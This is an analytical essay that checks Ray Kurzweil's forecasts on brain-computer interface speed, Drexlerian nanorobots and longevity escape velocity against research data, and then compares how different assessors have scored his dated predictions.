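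Two measurements can show that the rate rose and how fast it rose on average between them. They can't show the shape of the growth, because a straight line, an exponential and an S-curve can all pass through the same two points. They also can't show how large a forecast's error is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond estimated their error bands from how much past changes had varied, and here there is only one past change.

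### Cursors, handwriting and speech

In *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017) tested the kind of implanted system that led the field before 2021. Electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, let a paralysed person steer a cursor around an on-screen keyboard. Such systems peaked at 40 characters a minute, according to Willett, Avansino and colleagues (2021), in *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*. Some systems that read signals through the scalp reached 60, but users had to keep their eyes on panels of flashing lights.

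Sixty characters a minute is 480 bits a minute, or about 7% of the speed of speech. The forecast in the minutes was therefore about 15 times too high for 2020. The straight-line extrapolation was too low by a factor of nearly three, and the exponential one was too high by a factor of about 3,000.

The 2006 figure and the later ones may not come from the same kind of device. The quoted minutes mention only "spelling devices", and Nordmann says the electrodes were implanted. But Willett and colleagues give a range of 1 to 5 letters a minute for most spellers that read signals through the scalp, and the 2006 figure of five is at the top of that range. If it came from one of those spellers, the later records were set with a different technology.

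Even among implants, speed rose because researchers changed what they asked the user to do. In point-and-click typing, engineers could speed up the cursor only until decoding errors made it uncontrollable. Willett and colleagues instead asked a man paralysed from the neck down to try to write letters by hand, as if he were holding a pen. He reached 90 characters a minute, more than twice the cursor record. The brain activity behind a handwritten letter varies more over time than the activity behind a straight movement, so software can tell letters apart more easily.

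In 2023, two groups reported much faster systems that decoded attempted speech. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, worked with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. As she tried to say a sentence, a neural network estimated every 80 milliseconds the probability that she was producing each basic sound of English. A language model then chose the most probable words. Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, used electrodes on the surface of the brain rather than inside it, with a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke 18 years earlier.

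Both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong. Metzger and colleagues noted that speech-recognition software generally becomes useful below a 30% error rate, and about 45% of their test sentences were decoded without error. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, judged those error rates too high for reliable general communication. Their participant, a man with ALS, spoke more slowly but with far fewer errors. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) reported further results from the same man in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*.

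The table gives results for sentences that the participants copied from a screen.

| Study | What the person attempted | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2021 | Handwriting | Any spelling | 18 | 5.9% of characters |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Speech | 125,000 words | 62 | 23.8% of words |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Silent speech | 1,024 words | 78 | 25.5% of words |
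| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Speech | 125,000 words | 32 | 2.5% of words |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | Speech with sound | 125,000 words | 31 | Under 1% of words |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | Silent speech | 125,000 words | 50 | 3.5% of words |

Better software and more electrodes both helped reduce the errors. Willett and colleagues found that doubling the number of electrodes cut the error rate by about 43%. Card's group had twice as many electrodes in the speech area, which by that rule would have lowered the error rate from 23.8% to about 14%, but it fell to 2.5%. More training data and better decoding may explain much of the remaining drop, although the two participants also differed. The two measurements from 2002 and 2006 did not show any of these effects.

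### How late, and for how many people

The forecast is now about six years late, and the fastest of these systems still runs at about half the 150 words a minute of ordinary speech. A defender could choose a lower target, since *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* gives the range for speech as 90 to 170 words a minute. Metzger and colleagues reached 101 words a minute with a set of 50 stock sentences, but only in a simulation on recorded data, and a person limited to 50 sentences can't hold much of a conversation.

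Between the 2006 figure and Metzger's 78 words a minute in 2023, the rate doubled about every 2.6 years, though this comparison mixes different devices and ignores errors. At that pace, an interface would have reached 150 words a minute around the beginning of 2026, but none of these studies reports one that did. The recent progress has been in accuracy and everyday reliability, which bits per minute doesn't measure well.

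Still, a forecast of steady gains would have been further off by 2023. The straight line had reached only about 200 bits a minute by then, roughly one-eighteenth of the 3,700 or so that Metzger's system delivered. The forecast in the minutes was 7,200 by 2020, which badly missed the date but was only about twice the speed achieved by 2023.

The man in Card's studies shows what the technology can now do for one person. Over nearly two years, he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, averaging 56 words a minute. His earlier options, a head-controlled mouse and interpreters who could understand his speech, each allowed fewer than 7 words a minute. He kept a full-time job. But his own sentences were harder to decode than the test sentences. He marked 53% of them as completely correct at once, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% mostly correct.

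In these studies, only three people have used an interface to communicate at more than 50 words a minute. Willett and colleagues cite an estimate that one person in 100,000 has locked-in syndrome, the paralysis of nearly all voluntary muscles, which would be about 80,000 people worldwide. Card's participant has wires passing through his skull to a cart of computers. Trained carers need about 20 minutes to set up the system each day, and he can't take it out of the house. A single successful user shows that the technology is possible, but provides little evidence of how well it would work for people with different injuries.

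### Did a trend lead from concentration to speech?

In a footnote to his 2007 paper, Nordmann raised a stronger objection than the shortage of data, arguing that "there simply is no current trend" leading from the control of a device by concentration to a speech-like communication of thought. Spelling devices registered deliberate mental effort, whereas a thought has meaning, and scientists had tried for centuries to locate thoughts in the brain without clear progress. Some theories even hold that meanings exist between people rather than inside one head. If so, faster spelling wouldn't bring anyone closer to transmitting thoughts.

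In the 2008 article, Nordmann wrote that the critical limit on brain–computer communication was the great concentration a patient needed to send each bit. He predicted that removing this limit would require much more knowledge of how specific thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain. He joked that computers would eventually transmit our thoughts before we had them.

The results support his point about thoughts but contradict the practical prediction. Researchers made communication much faster without learning to read thoughts. They decoded the commands that the brain sends to the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, and the user still chooses the words. Willett and colleagues had also placed electrodes in part of Broca's area, which scientists have long associated with planning speech. A simple program could identify which of 50 words the woman was attempting 94% of the time using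 signals from the motor area, but less than 12% of the time using signals from Broca's area.

This also weakens the claim that nobody was on a path to conversational speed. By 2006 researchers had shown that a paralysed man could move a cursor using electrodes in his motor cortex. They later extended that approach to the more complex movements of handwriting and speech. More recently, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Handwriting Trajectories from Intracortical Brain Signals for Brain‐to‐Text Communication*, reconstructed complex handwritten characters, and *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a man who types by attempting finger movements on an imagined keyboard. A forecaster in 2006 could have argued from this line of research that speech was a plausible next target. The passage Nordmann quotes from the minutes doesn't include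 that argument.

Concentration was less of an obstacle than Nordmann expected, at least for one user. Card's participant could use the system for up to 19 hours at a stretch. He switched to silent speech, moving his face without making a sound, because it took less effort. Using the system still took some effort. Card and colleagues found that fatigue affected accuracy, though they didn't measure fatigue systematically.

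Nordmann also made the enthusiasts sound more extravagant than his evidence showed. In 2008 he cited a US government report for the claim that methods like these might replace speech when speed mattered. In his own 2007 paper, he had quoted the sentence with its subject, "visual communication", which doesn't obviously require a brain interface.

Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, is closer to what Nordmann had in mind than the silent speech in the table, where participants tried to move their mouths. In 2025 Erin Kunz, Francis Willett and colleagues reported decoding imagined sentences in real time, in a study with four participants. Inner speech produced activity in the motor cortex that was similar to that of attempted speech but weaker. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, even the best result had about a quarter of the words wrong. Because participants didn't need to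 attempt a movement, Nordmann's distinction between effort and thought is less sharp than it was in 2007. But the software recovered words that participants had already formed, so the study doesn't support the idea of sending a thought that a person hasn't yet put into words.

Communication also still runs in one direction, as it did in 2006 according to the workshop minutes. The 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes that speech systems don't stimulate the brain to give the user feedback. Kurzweil's nanorobots would have to both read signals from the brain and send signals into it, so even a speech interface that matched natural conversation would demonstrate only part of what he forecast.

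## Nanorobots and unlimited lifespans: forecasts without a working device

Kurzweil could extrapolate from early results when he forecast brain–computer interfaces, but for nanorobots he had only designs on paper. His forecasts of very long lives depend partly on the same designs.

### The jobs and the dates

In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicts that nanobots in the brain will supply virtual reality by 2029. He also expects nanobots to do medical work, such as treating disease from inside the bloodstream, and hopes they will help to recreate his dead father. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his plan, in which nanobots collect DNA from around his father's grave and memories from the brains of people who knew him.

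Kurzweil also forecast when the technology to build these robots would arrive. In December 2003, he predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that by the 2020s people would be using molecular assembly to fight disease, poverty and pollution. His 2005 book put "full molecular nanotechnology" at around 2025, as the physicist Richard Jones recalls in *The slow road to digital matter*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. According to a review in Business Standard, Kurzweil's 2024 book predicts that nanobots will connect the brain's outer layer to the cloud during the 2030s.

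Kurzweil's forecast date for robots in the brain has slipped by only a few years, from about 2030 to some time in the 2030s. But the manufacturing technology, which he expected around 2025, hasn't arrived.

### Drexler's assembler

Kurzweil took the manufacturing method from Eric Drexler, the engineer who described the "grey goo" scenario. Drexler's computer-controlled "molecular assembler" would hold a reactive molecule and move it to a chosen spot on the product, so that a bond forms only there. Chemists normally mix vast numbers of molecules and let them collide at random.

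Drexler's best evidence is the living cell. A ribosome builds proteins one amino acid at a time, following genetic instructions, so molecular machines that build things to order are clearly possible. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* describes his further argument that researchers should be able to do much better than biology, because they can plan and use stronger materials, while evolution had only soft materials and random trial and error.

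Some arithmetic shows how much such a factory would have to do. A cube of diamond one micrometre across, much smaller than a red blood cell, contains about 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms. Drexler expected a tool to perform around a million reactions per second. If each reaction added one atom, a single tool would need

1.8 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10⁵ seconds,

or about two days, to build one cube. Filling a brain with billions of robots would therefore take an enormous number of tools working at once. Drexler's answer was that the machines would make more machines.

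### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, attacked the idea in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). The line under the headline asked how soon these robots would appear and answered "never". Smalley had two objections:

- **Fat fingers.** To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom near the reaction site. Its fingers would also consist of atoms, and there isn't room for enough of them.
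- **Sticky fingers.** The atom being moved would bond to the finger, which then couldn't let go in the right place.

Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without a finger for each atom. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so the machine only has to position whole molecules. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced this letter and the three that followed.

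Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked what medium it would work in. He said that enzymes need water, and that nothing working in water could make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology relies on. If Drexler had an alternative that worked without water, Smalley wanted to know its chemistry.

Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and keeping other molecules apart would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would perform some of a solvent's usual functions. In his last letter, Smalley conceded that a robot arm could cause a reaction by pushing two molecules together, but he thought it would usually be the wrong reaction. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very,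 very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a machine Drexler hadn't designed. Smalley also overstated the need for water. Chemists at MIT had shown in the 1980s that many enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

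Smalley's request for a list of reactions was fair, though, and experiments have only begun to produce one. In 2008 a group led from Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope to swap individual tin and silicon atoms on a surface at room temperature, writing the letters "Si" with a dozen atoms in about an hour and a half. This shows that a mechanical tool can pick up and release single atoms, at least in this case. At the same pace, building a diamond cube one micrometre wide would take about 2.5 million years.

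### Jones's objection

Jones doubts that even a perfect robot with diamond gears, built by a working assembler, would work inside a person. He explained the problem in a 2008 magazine article, "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture", which Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* quotes at length.

A robot the size of a cell would move through water as if through molasses. A person who stops swimming glides on for a metre or so, but the physicist Edward Purcell calculated that a bacterium would coast for less than the width of an atom. Water molecules would also bombard the robot constantly, and heat would make its parts flex and stretch, even if they were made of diamond. This is a problem for a gearbox, which needs parts that keep their shape. Surfaces that come close together also tend to stick, and proteins in the blood would cling to the robot and could clog it.

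Cells exploit these conditions. Their proteins fold as the water jostles them, and their motors use the same random motion to move. Jones therefore expects successful machines in the body to be soft and resemble biology. A miniature factory robot would constantly have to work against its surroundings.

In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on Soft Machines, Jones had already turned his doubts into research questions. He asked, for example, whether tiny diamond parts would keep their designed surfaces, since some small diamond clusters acquire a graphite-like coating. He also pointed out that Drexler's electric motor existed only in outline and would need extremely precise positioning despite thermal noise.

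His most telling question is about what he calls feed-throughs. A diamond machine needs a sealed interior, because stray molecules would react with its parts and ruin them. But a medical robot has to take in some molecules and release others, so it needs a gate that admits the right molecule and almost never lets in water or oxygen. Biological pumps are not good enough for this, because they work by flexing and regularly let the wrong molecules through.

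Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who design diamond nanorobots, answered Jones point by point. They said these were known research problems that need not stop the project, because engineers could design coatings that repel proteins and put the gears inside sealed housings. Jones replied in Soft Machines' *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity* that such coatings work much less well in the body than in the lab, and that sealed housings still have the feed-through problem. A computer chip can survive in a dusty office because only electrical signals have to get in and out.

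Jones accepts that none of this proves diamond nanorobots physically impossible. His case is more useful than Smalley's "never" for judging a forecast date, because he identifies problems that researchers would have to solve before anyone could build the devices. When an interviewer later asked him about progress on the six challenges, he answered "Not a great deal", according to Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*.

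Jones also looked up the research Kurzweil had cited for nanobots that communicate with neurons. The results were real, but they supported much less than Kurzweil claimed. Kurzweil wrote that the Max Planck Institute's neuron transistors needed no physical contact with the neurons, but Jones found that the cells had to touch the transistor and that the researchers had grown them there in a flat layer. Kurzweil also claimed that quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, could communicate with neurons without contact. The researchers he cited had only attached the dots to nerve cells, and they suggested that future devices could control neurons.

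### Why progress has been slow

Drexler's supporters blame politics for the lack of progress. Freitas and Merkle said there had been "zero years" of intense research on diamond nanomachines because nobody had funded it. Another supporter, Josh Hall, thinks $1 billion a year for a decade would have been enough, according to Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*. Jones sees "close to zero progress" since 2005 and agrees that American scientists treated Drexler unfairly. But he points out that they had no power over laboratories in China, Japan or Europe, where such a valuable technology would also have attracted money.

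*Nanotechnology* (1995, updated July 2026), a web notebook by a former believer, also reports that even people inspired by Drexler ended up working on wetter, more chemical projects. Funding alone does not easily explain this.

The supporters are right that slow progress is weaker evidence against the machines when research has been lacking. But that point doesn't help Kurzweil's date, which assumed the research would happen. His remaining hope is that human-level AI will solve the problems quickly. An AI could plausibly speed up the design work, but Jones doubts it would help much if rigid machines are the wrong design for the body.

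### What nanorobots can do now

Researchers build very small medical devices, which many of them call robots. In 2012 a group that included Shawn Douglas made one entirely from DNA. According to Harvard Medical School, it could find diseased cells and deliver a payload to kill or reprogram them. Later groups tested similar devices in animals. The table compares some of the best recent work with what Kurzweil's forecasts require.

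| Device | Size | Power and control | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA tube carrying a clotting enzyme (China and Arizona, 2018) | 90 by 19 nanometres | No power; opens when it meets a protein found on tumour blood vessels | Mice; pigs for safety |
| Hydrogel sphere carrying a cancer drug (Caltech, 2024) | 30 micrometres | Ultrasound and magnets outside the body | Mouse bladders |
| Magnetic drug capsule (ETH Zurich, 2025) | Under 2 millimetres | Magnets outside the body | Pigs and sheep |
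| Programmable swimming robot (Pennsylvania and Michigan, 2025) | 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres | Light; computer and temperature sensor on board | Liquid in a laboratory |
| Kurzweil's nanorobot | About 7 micrometres or less | Computer and wireless link on board | Not built |

The DNA tube is small enough for a capillary, but it has no computer and drifts in the blood until it meets its target, then opens once. In the mouse experiments it cut off the blood supply to tumours, so it may become a useful drug. A surgeon can steer the capsule, but it is far too wide for a capillary and needs large magnets around the patient.

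The swimming robot from Pennsylvania and Michigan comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a robot, because it senses, computes and moves without outside control. But it has about 33,000 times the volume of a red blood cell, and it runs on light, which it couldn't get inside a brain.

Even at the rate of miniaturization Kurzweil described, the swimming robot would not be small enough until about 2047, which is later than the 2030s he forecast. In 2001 he wrote that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. The robot's longest side would have to shrink from 300 micrometres to 7, a factor of 43, which would take about 22 years at that rate. This estimate is generous to the forecast because it assumes that everything on board can shrink together.

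Some parts, such as radio antennas, don't shrink well. Kurzweil told MIT Technology Review that the scanning robots would share a wireless network. An efficient radio antenna is about a quarter of a wavelength long, so a 7-micrometre antenna would use a wavelength of about 28 micrometres. Water absorbs that radiation within a small fraction of a millimetre. Engineers could use ultrasound or accept a very inefficient antenna, but then each robot would need more power or a receiver close by.

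Soft designs of the kind Jones favours have reached far more people. The mRNA covid vaccines used fatty particles, about 100 nanometres across, that assemble themselves and carry their contents into cells. Biologists at Tufts University have also made "anthrobots" from human windpipe cells. Charles River's *Tiny Robots Made of Human Cells Repair Neural Tissue* describes how damaged nerve tissue in a dish healed within three days under a clump of them. But neither can be programmed as Kurzweil's forecast requires, and by the end of 2025 nobody had reported a human trial of a cell-sized robot that could steer itself through the blood.

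### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" before nanorobots are available. At that point, each year of medical progress at least makes up for the remaining life expectancy a person loses by growing a year older. Suppose a 60-year-old can expect to live another 23 years. At 61, without any medical progress, she could expect a little over 22 more. If progress during the year has kept the figure at 23, she has reached escape velocity.

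Aubrey de Grey, who popularised the idea, argued that the first treatments would only have to repair enough damage to give a 60-year-old another couple of decades, not cure ageing, because researchers would have better treatments by then. Kurzweil told Science Friday that reaching escape velocity doesn't mean living forever. Someone with a constant 1% risk of dying each year could still die tomorrow, even though they would live another 100 years on average.

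It is possible to work out roughly how fast medicine would have to improve. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years of age, so each birthday multiplies it by 2^(1/8), or about 1.09. To cancel that, death rates at every age would have to fall by

1 − 2^(−1/8) ≈ 8.3% a year.

More generally, gaining g years of life expectancy per year requires death rates to fall by 1 − 2^(−g/8).

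| Gain in life expectancy per year | Fall in adult death rates needed each year |
|---|---|
| 0.2 years | 1.7% |
| Four months | 2.8% |
| Half a year | 4.2% |
| One year (escape velocity) | 8.3% |

In recent decades, adult death rates in rich countries have typically fallen by 1% to 2% a year. Medicine would have to improve at least four times as fast, and keep doing so.

Kurzweil's article *Reinventing humanity* cites an estimate by Freitas that eliminating half of all medically preventable conditions would extend life expectancy to about 150 years. By the same rule, however, halving the death rate at every age would add only about eight years. To reach 150, doctors would also have to stop the risk of death from rising with age, so the estimate must already assume something close to a cure for ageing.

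### The claim of 2001

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called the human lifespan "another one of those exponential trends". He wrote that people had gained a few days of life expectancy per year in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks per year in the nineteenth, and "almost a half a year every year" by 2001. He predicted that within ten years the gain would exceed one year per year.

Official figures show life expectancy rising by less than the claimed half-year annually. US life expectancy at birth rose from 70.8 years in 1970 to 76.8 in 2000, or 0.2 years annually. The United Nations estimates that life expectancy worldwide rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, or about 0.3 annually. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long people can live with the best medicine available.

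Even if Kurzweil's figures were right, they wouldn't support his forecast that life expectancy would be growing by a full year every year by 2011. The annual gain rises from two weeks in about 1850 to half a year in 2001, a 13-fold increase, so it doubled about every 41 years. At that rate, it would reach a full year in the early 2040s. With a more realistic gain of a quarter of a year in 2001, the same method gives a date after 2100.

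US life expectancy rose by 1.7 years between 2001 and 2011, to 78.7. It then stalled, fell sharply during the covid pandemic and recovered to 79.0 in 2024. Kurzweil's forecast is about remaining life expectancy, but that grew no faster. A 65-year-old American could expect about two more years of life in 2024 than in 2000, a gain of about one month per year.

US life expectancy rose by more than a year in 2022, from 76.4 to 77.5, because fewer people died of covid. Evidence of escape velocity would therefore require such gains for several years in a row.

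### How the date has moved

| Year of the statement | Forecast | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | More than a year gained every year | 2011 | 10 |
| 2006 | Radical life extension | About 2026 | 20 |
| 2009 | Rejuvenation | 2024 | 15 |
| 2024 | Longevity escape velocity | By 2030 | 6 |
| 2025 | Longevity escape velocity | About 2032 | 7 |

In Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), Kurzweil forecast that radical life extension was "only a couple of decades away". *Machines of Loving Grace* reports his 2009 forecast, and Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gives the date in his latest book. He mentioned 2032 in a lecture at MIT in autumn 2025. These forecasts don't all describe quite the same event, but the first and last are close. They were made 24 years apart, and the predicted date in the last is 21 years later than in the first.

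Kurzweil now limits the forecast to people who look after their health. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he says they will reach escape velocity between 2029 and 2035, and that scientific progress already gives them back as much as four months per year. No official table covers such people, but rich Americans are a reasonable substitute, since they smoke less and can afford good care. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that life expectancy for the richest 5% rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 for women between 2001 and 2014, or a little over two months per year for men and under three for women.

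### Two studies of the slowdown

Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel reported in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) that women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen by almost three months per year since 1840. It had repeatedly passed limits proposed by experts. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at about 65 years, not knowing that women in New Zealand already lived longer than that on average. This record is the best historical argument for expecting further gains, but the rise was linear and only about a quarter as fast as escape velocity requires.

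In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) used death records from 1990 to 2019 to test whether the gains in life expectancy had continued. The records covered the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. The researchers counted a gain of 0.3 years per calendar year as radical life extension, less than a third of the gain Kurzweil predicts. They found that gains had slowed overall since 1990, and concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100 unless somebody found a way to slow ageing itself.

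Olshansky's group used period life expectancy, which combines the death rates of a single year and can mislead when those rates are changing. José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas instead grouped people by birth year in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025). They studied people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Most of these people are still alive, so the researchers used six forecasting methods to estimate how long they would live.

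For people born between 1900 and 1938, average lifespan rose by about five and a half months with each birth year. For the later generations, the forecast gain was between two and a half and three and a half months, depending on the method, and none of these generations was forecast to live to 100 on average. Kurzweil's figure of "almost half a year" would have been about right for people born early in the twentieth century, but as a rate of progress it was out of date in 2001.

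More than half of the slowdown came from slower declines in deaths before age five. Saving a baby adds about 80 years to one life, so the huge fall in infant deaths raised life expectancy quickly. Rich countries can't repeat that, because where five babies in 1,000 die, saving all of them would add only 0.4 years (0.005 × 80) to life expectancy. Future gains have to come mainly from older people, and Andrade and colleagues found that even doubling the expected improvement in adult survival wouldn't restore the earlier pace.

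### A therapy nobody has invented

Defenders can fairly reply to both studies that death records show only the effects of medicine people have already received. If somebody invents a treatment that reverses ageing, past trends will no longer be a reliable guide to lifespans. Olshansky and colleagues allow for this with their "unless", and Andrade's group also excluded major breakthroughs from their forecasts.

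However, Kurzweil based his 2001 forecast of escape velocity on an exponential trend in lifespans. If past mortality can't be used to predict what a new therapy will do, it can't be used to predict that one will arrive by 2011 or 2032 either. A defender who makes this argument needs separate evidence for the therapy and its date.

Kurzweil usually supports his forecast of unlimited lifespans with trends in related technology. In 2006 he wrote that the ability to understand and reprogram the biology of ageing was doubling every year, and he now points to AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins. Research tools have improved enormously, with the cost of reading a human genome falling from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 twenty years later. Over the same period, the remaining life expectancy of older Americans rose by about a month per year. Cheaper tools may eventually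 produce a treatment for ageing, but so far their progress has been a very poor guide to how long people live.

Life-extending therapy has some experimental support. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice by roughly a tenth or more, even when researchers start giving it late in life. Nobody has shown that it does the same for people, and a single gain of that size would fall far short of escape velocity, which requires another comparable advance every few years. Trials that measure survival in people also take years, so if an AI designed a successful treatment in 2029, doctors could hardly know by 2032 how much longer their patients would live.

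## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have been scored

Kurzweil's record on life expectancy is poor, but he correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. A critic or supporter could give a misleading picture of his record by citing only one of these examples. Grading a whole list of predictions avoids this selection. Several people have tried this, mostly with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009 and 2019 in the present tense. Their estimates of his hit rate range from 7% to 94%.

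### The scores

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov, who seems to admire Kurzweil, listed seven predictions for 2009 that appeared to have failed. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions for that year. By his count, 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Three were partially correct, two were about ten years off, and one, which he called tongue in cheek, was wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) calculates that the first two groups make up 94.4% of the total.

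Kurzweil published the full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), later that year. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and graded 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, later quoted 86% as Kurzweil's accuracy since the 1990s, although the figure covers only one book's predictions for 2009.

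John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, wrote the *IEEE Spectrum* article. He argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of his predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to prove wrong, but he didn't produce a score of his own.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers from the websites Less Wrong and Reddit to rate statements as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or say that they couldn't decide. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, because few volunteers were likely to finish. One judged all 172 and another only 10. Of the nine volunteers'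 531 judgements, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false.

A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, judged the same statements more harshly, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. These volunteers chose which statements to judge, and usually only one person judged each, so their result is less reliable.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. The 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. They found 12% true, another 12% weakly true and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* In 2022 the engineer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest score, 7%. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited to support the 86% figure, and judged 4 of 59 predictions correct.

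| Assessor | What they judged | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | From entirely correct to wrong | 94% entirely or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | Correct, essentially correct, partially correct, wrong | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Rennie, 2010 | A selection | None | Critical, without a score |
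| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | Five points, from true to false | 27% true, 15% weakly true, 11% undecided, 14% weakly false, 32% false |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | The same statements, except one | The same | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | The same | 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false, 52% false |
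| Luu, 2022 | 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list | Right or wrong | 7% right |

All of these scores predate ChatGPT, which made language models popular from late 2022. Someone grading the list today would find that more of the software predictions for 2019 have come true, though years late.

### Splitting, lateness and reading

The most informative comparison is between Kurzweil's 86% and the 42% from Armstrong's nine volunteers, because both concern the same year in the same book. Some of the gap comes from counting. Armstrong found 25 more statements than Kurzweil, so he must have split some predictions that Kurzweil kept whole. If every extra statement was a miss, Kurzweil's 127 hits would become

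127 ÷ 172 ≈ 74%.

Lateness could account for a little more. Kurzweil expected most of his 12 "essentially correct" predictions to come true soon. Armstrong also allowed for lateness by accepting anything true by 2011. Even if Armstrong's volunteers had rejected all 12, the result would have been 115 ÷ 172, or 67%.

Splitting and lateness together therefore explain at most 19 of the 44 points between the two scores. This assumes that both lists cover the same passages and that each prediction Kurzweil called correct contains at least one correct statement. Another six points come from the "cannot decide" answers, since the volunteers' figure rises to 48% without them. The remaining 19 or so points must come from how people read Kurzweil's words and what they thought the world was like in 2009.

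Armstrong had already tried a smaller test, in which he chose ten of the book's 63 paragraphs about 2009 at random and graded them himself. He found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. Suppose that all hit rates from 0% to 100% were equally likely beforehand. After five hits and four misses, the probability of a hit rate p is proportional to

p⁵(1 − p)⁴,

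which has a mean of 6/11, or about 55%. The chance that the true rate was as high as Kurzweil's 86% is less than 1%. If Armstrong had changed one miss to a hit and counted the unclassifiable paragraph as another, it would still be only about 5%.

This rules out an unlucky draw as the main explanation. It doesn't rule out a difference in standards, because the calculation is based on Armstrong's verdicts. Two readers regraded the same ten paragraphs. One gave Kurzweil four out of ten and called that generous. The other gave him one or two, and said he had required every part of a paragraph to be basically right, whereas Armstrong had given some credit when most of it was. The second reader added that Kurzweil would have done better if each sentence had been scored separately.

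Splitting a prediction into separate statements can raise its score as well as lower it. In one passage about 2009, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. The passage is false as a single prediction but scores 50% as two statements, because local roads were still conventional, as anyone in 1999 could have guessed. A companion piece, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, instructed the nine volunteers to judge each statement separately and not to mark it down for being trivial.

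Raters also disagree when they follow the same rules. In the 2019 exercise, Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of each statement's ratings, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. The average was 0.97, where 0 would mean everyone agreed and 2 would mean half said true and half said false. Open Philanthropy notes that panellists who rated a very different set of forecasts also differed greatly on how many had come true.

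### Computers in clothing and jewellery

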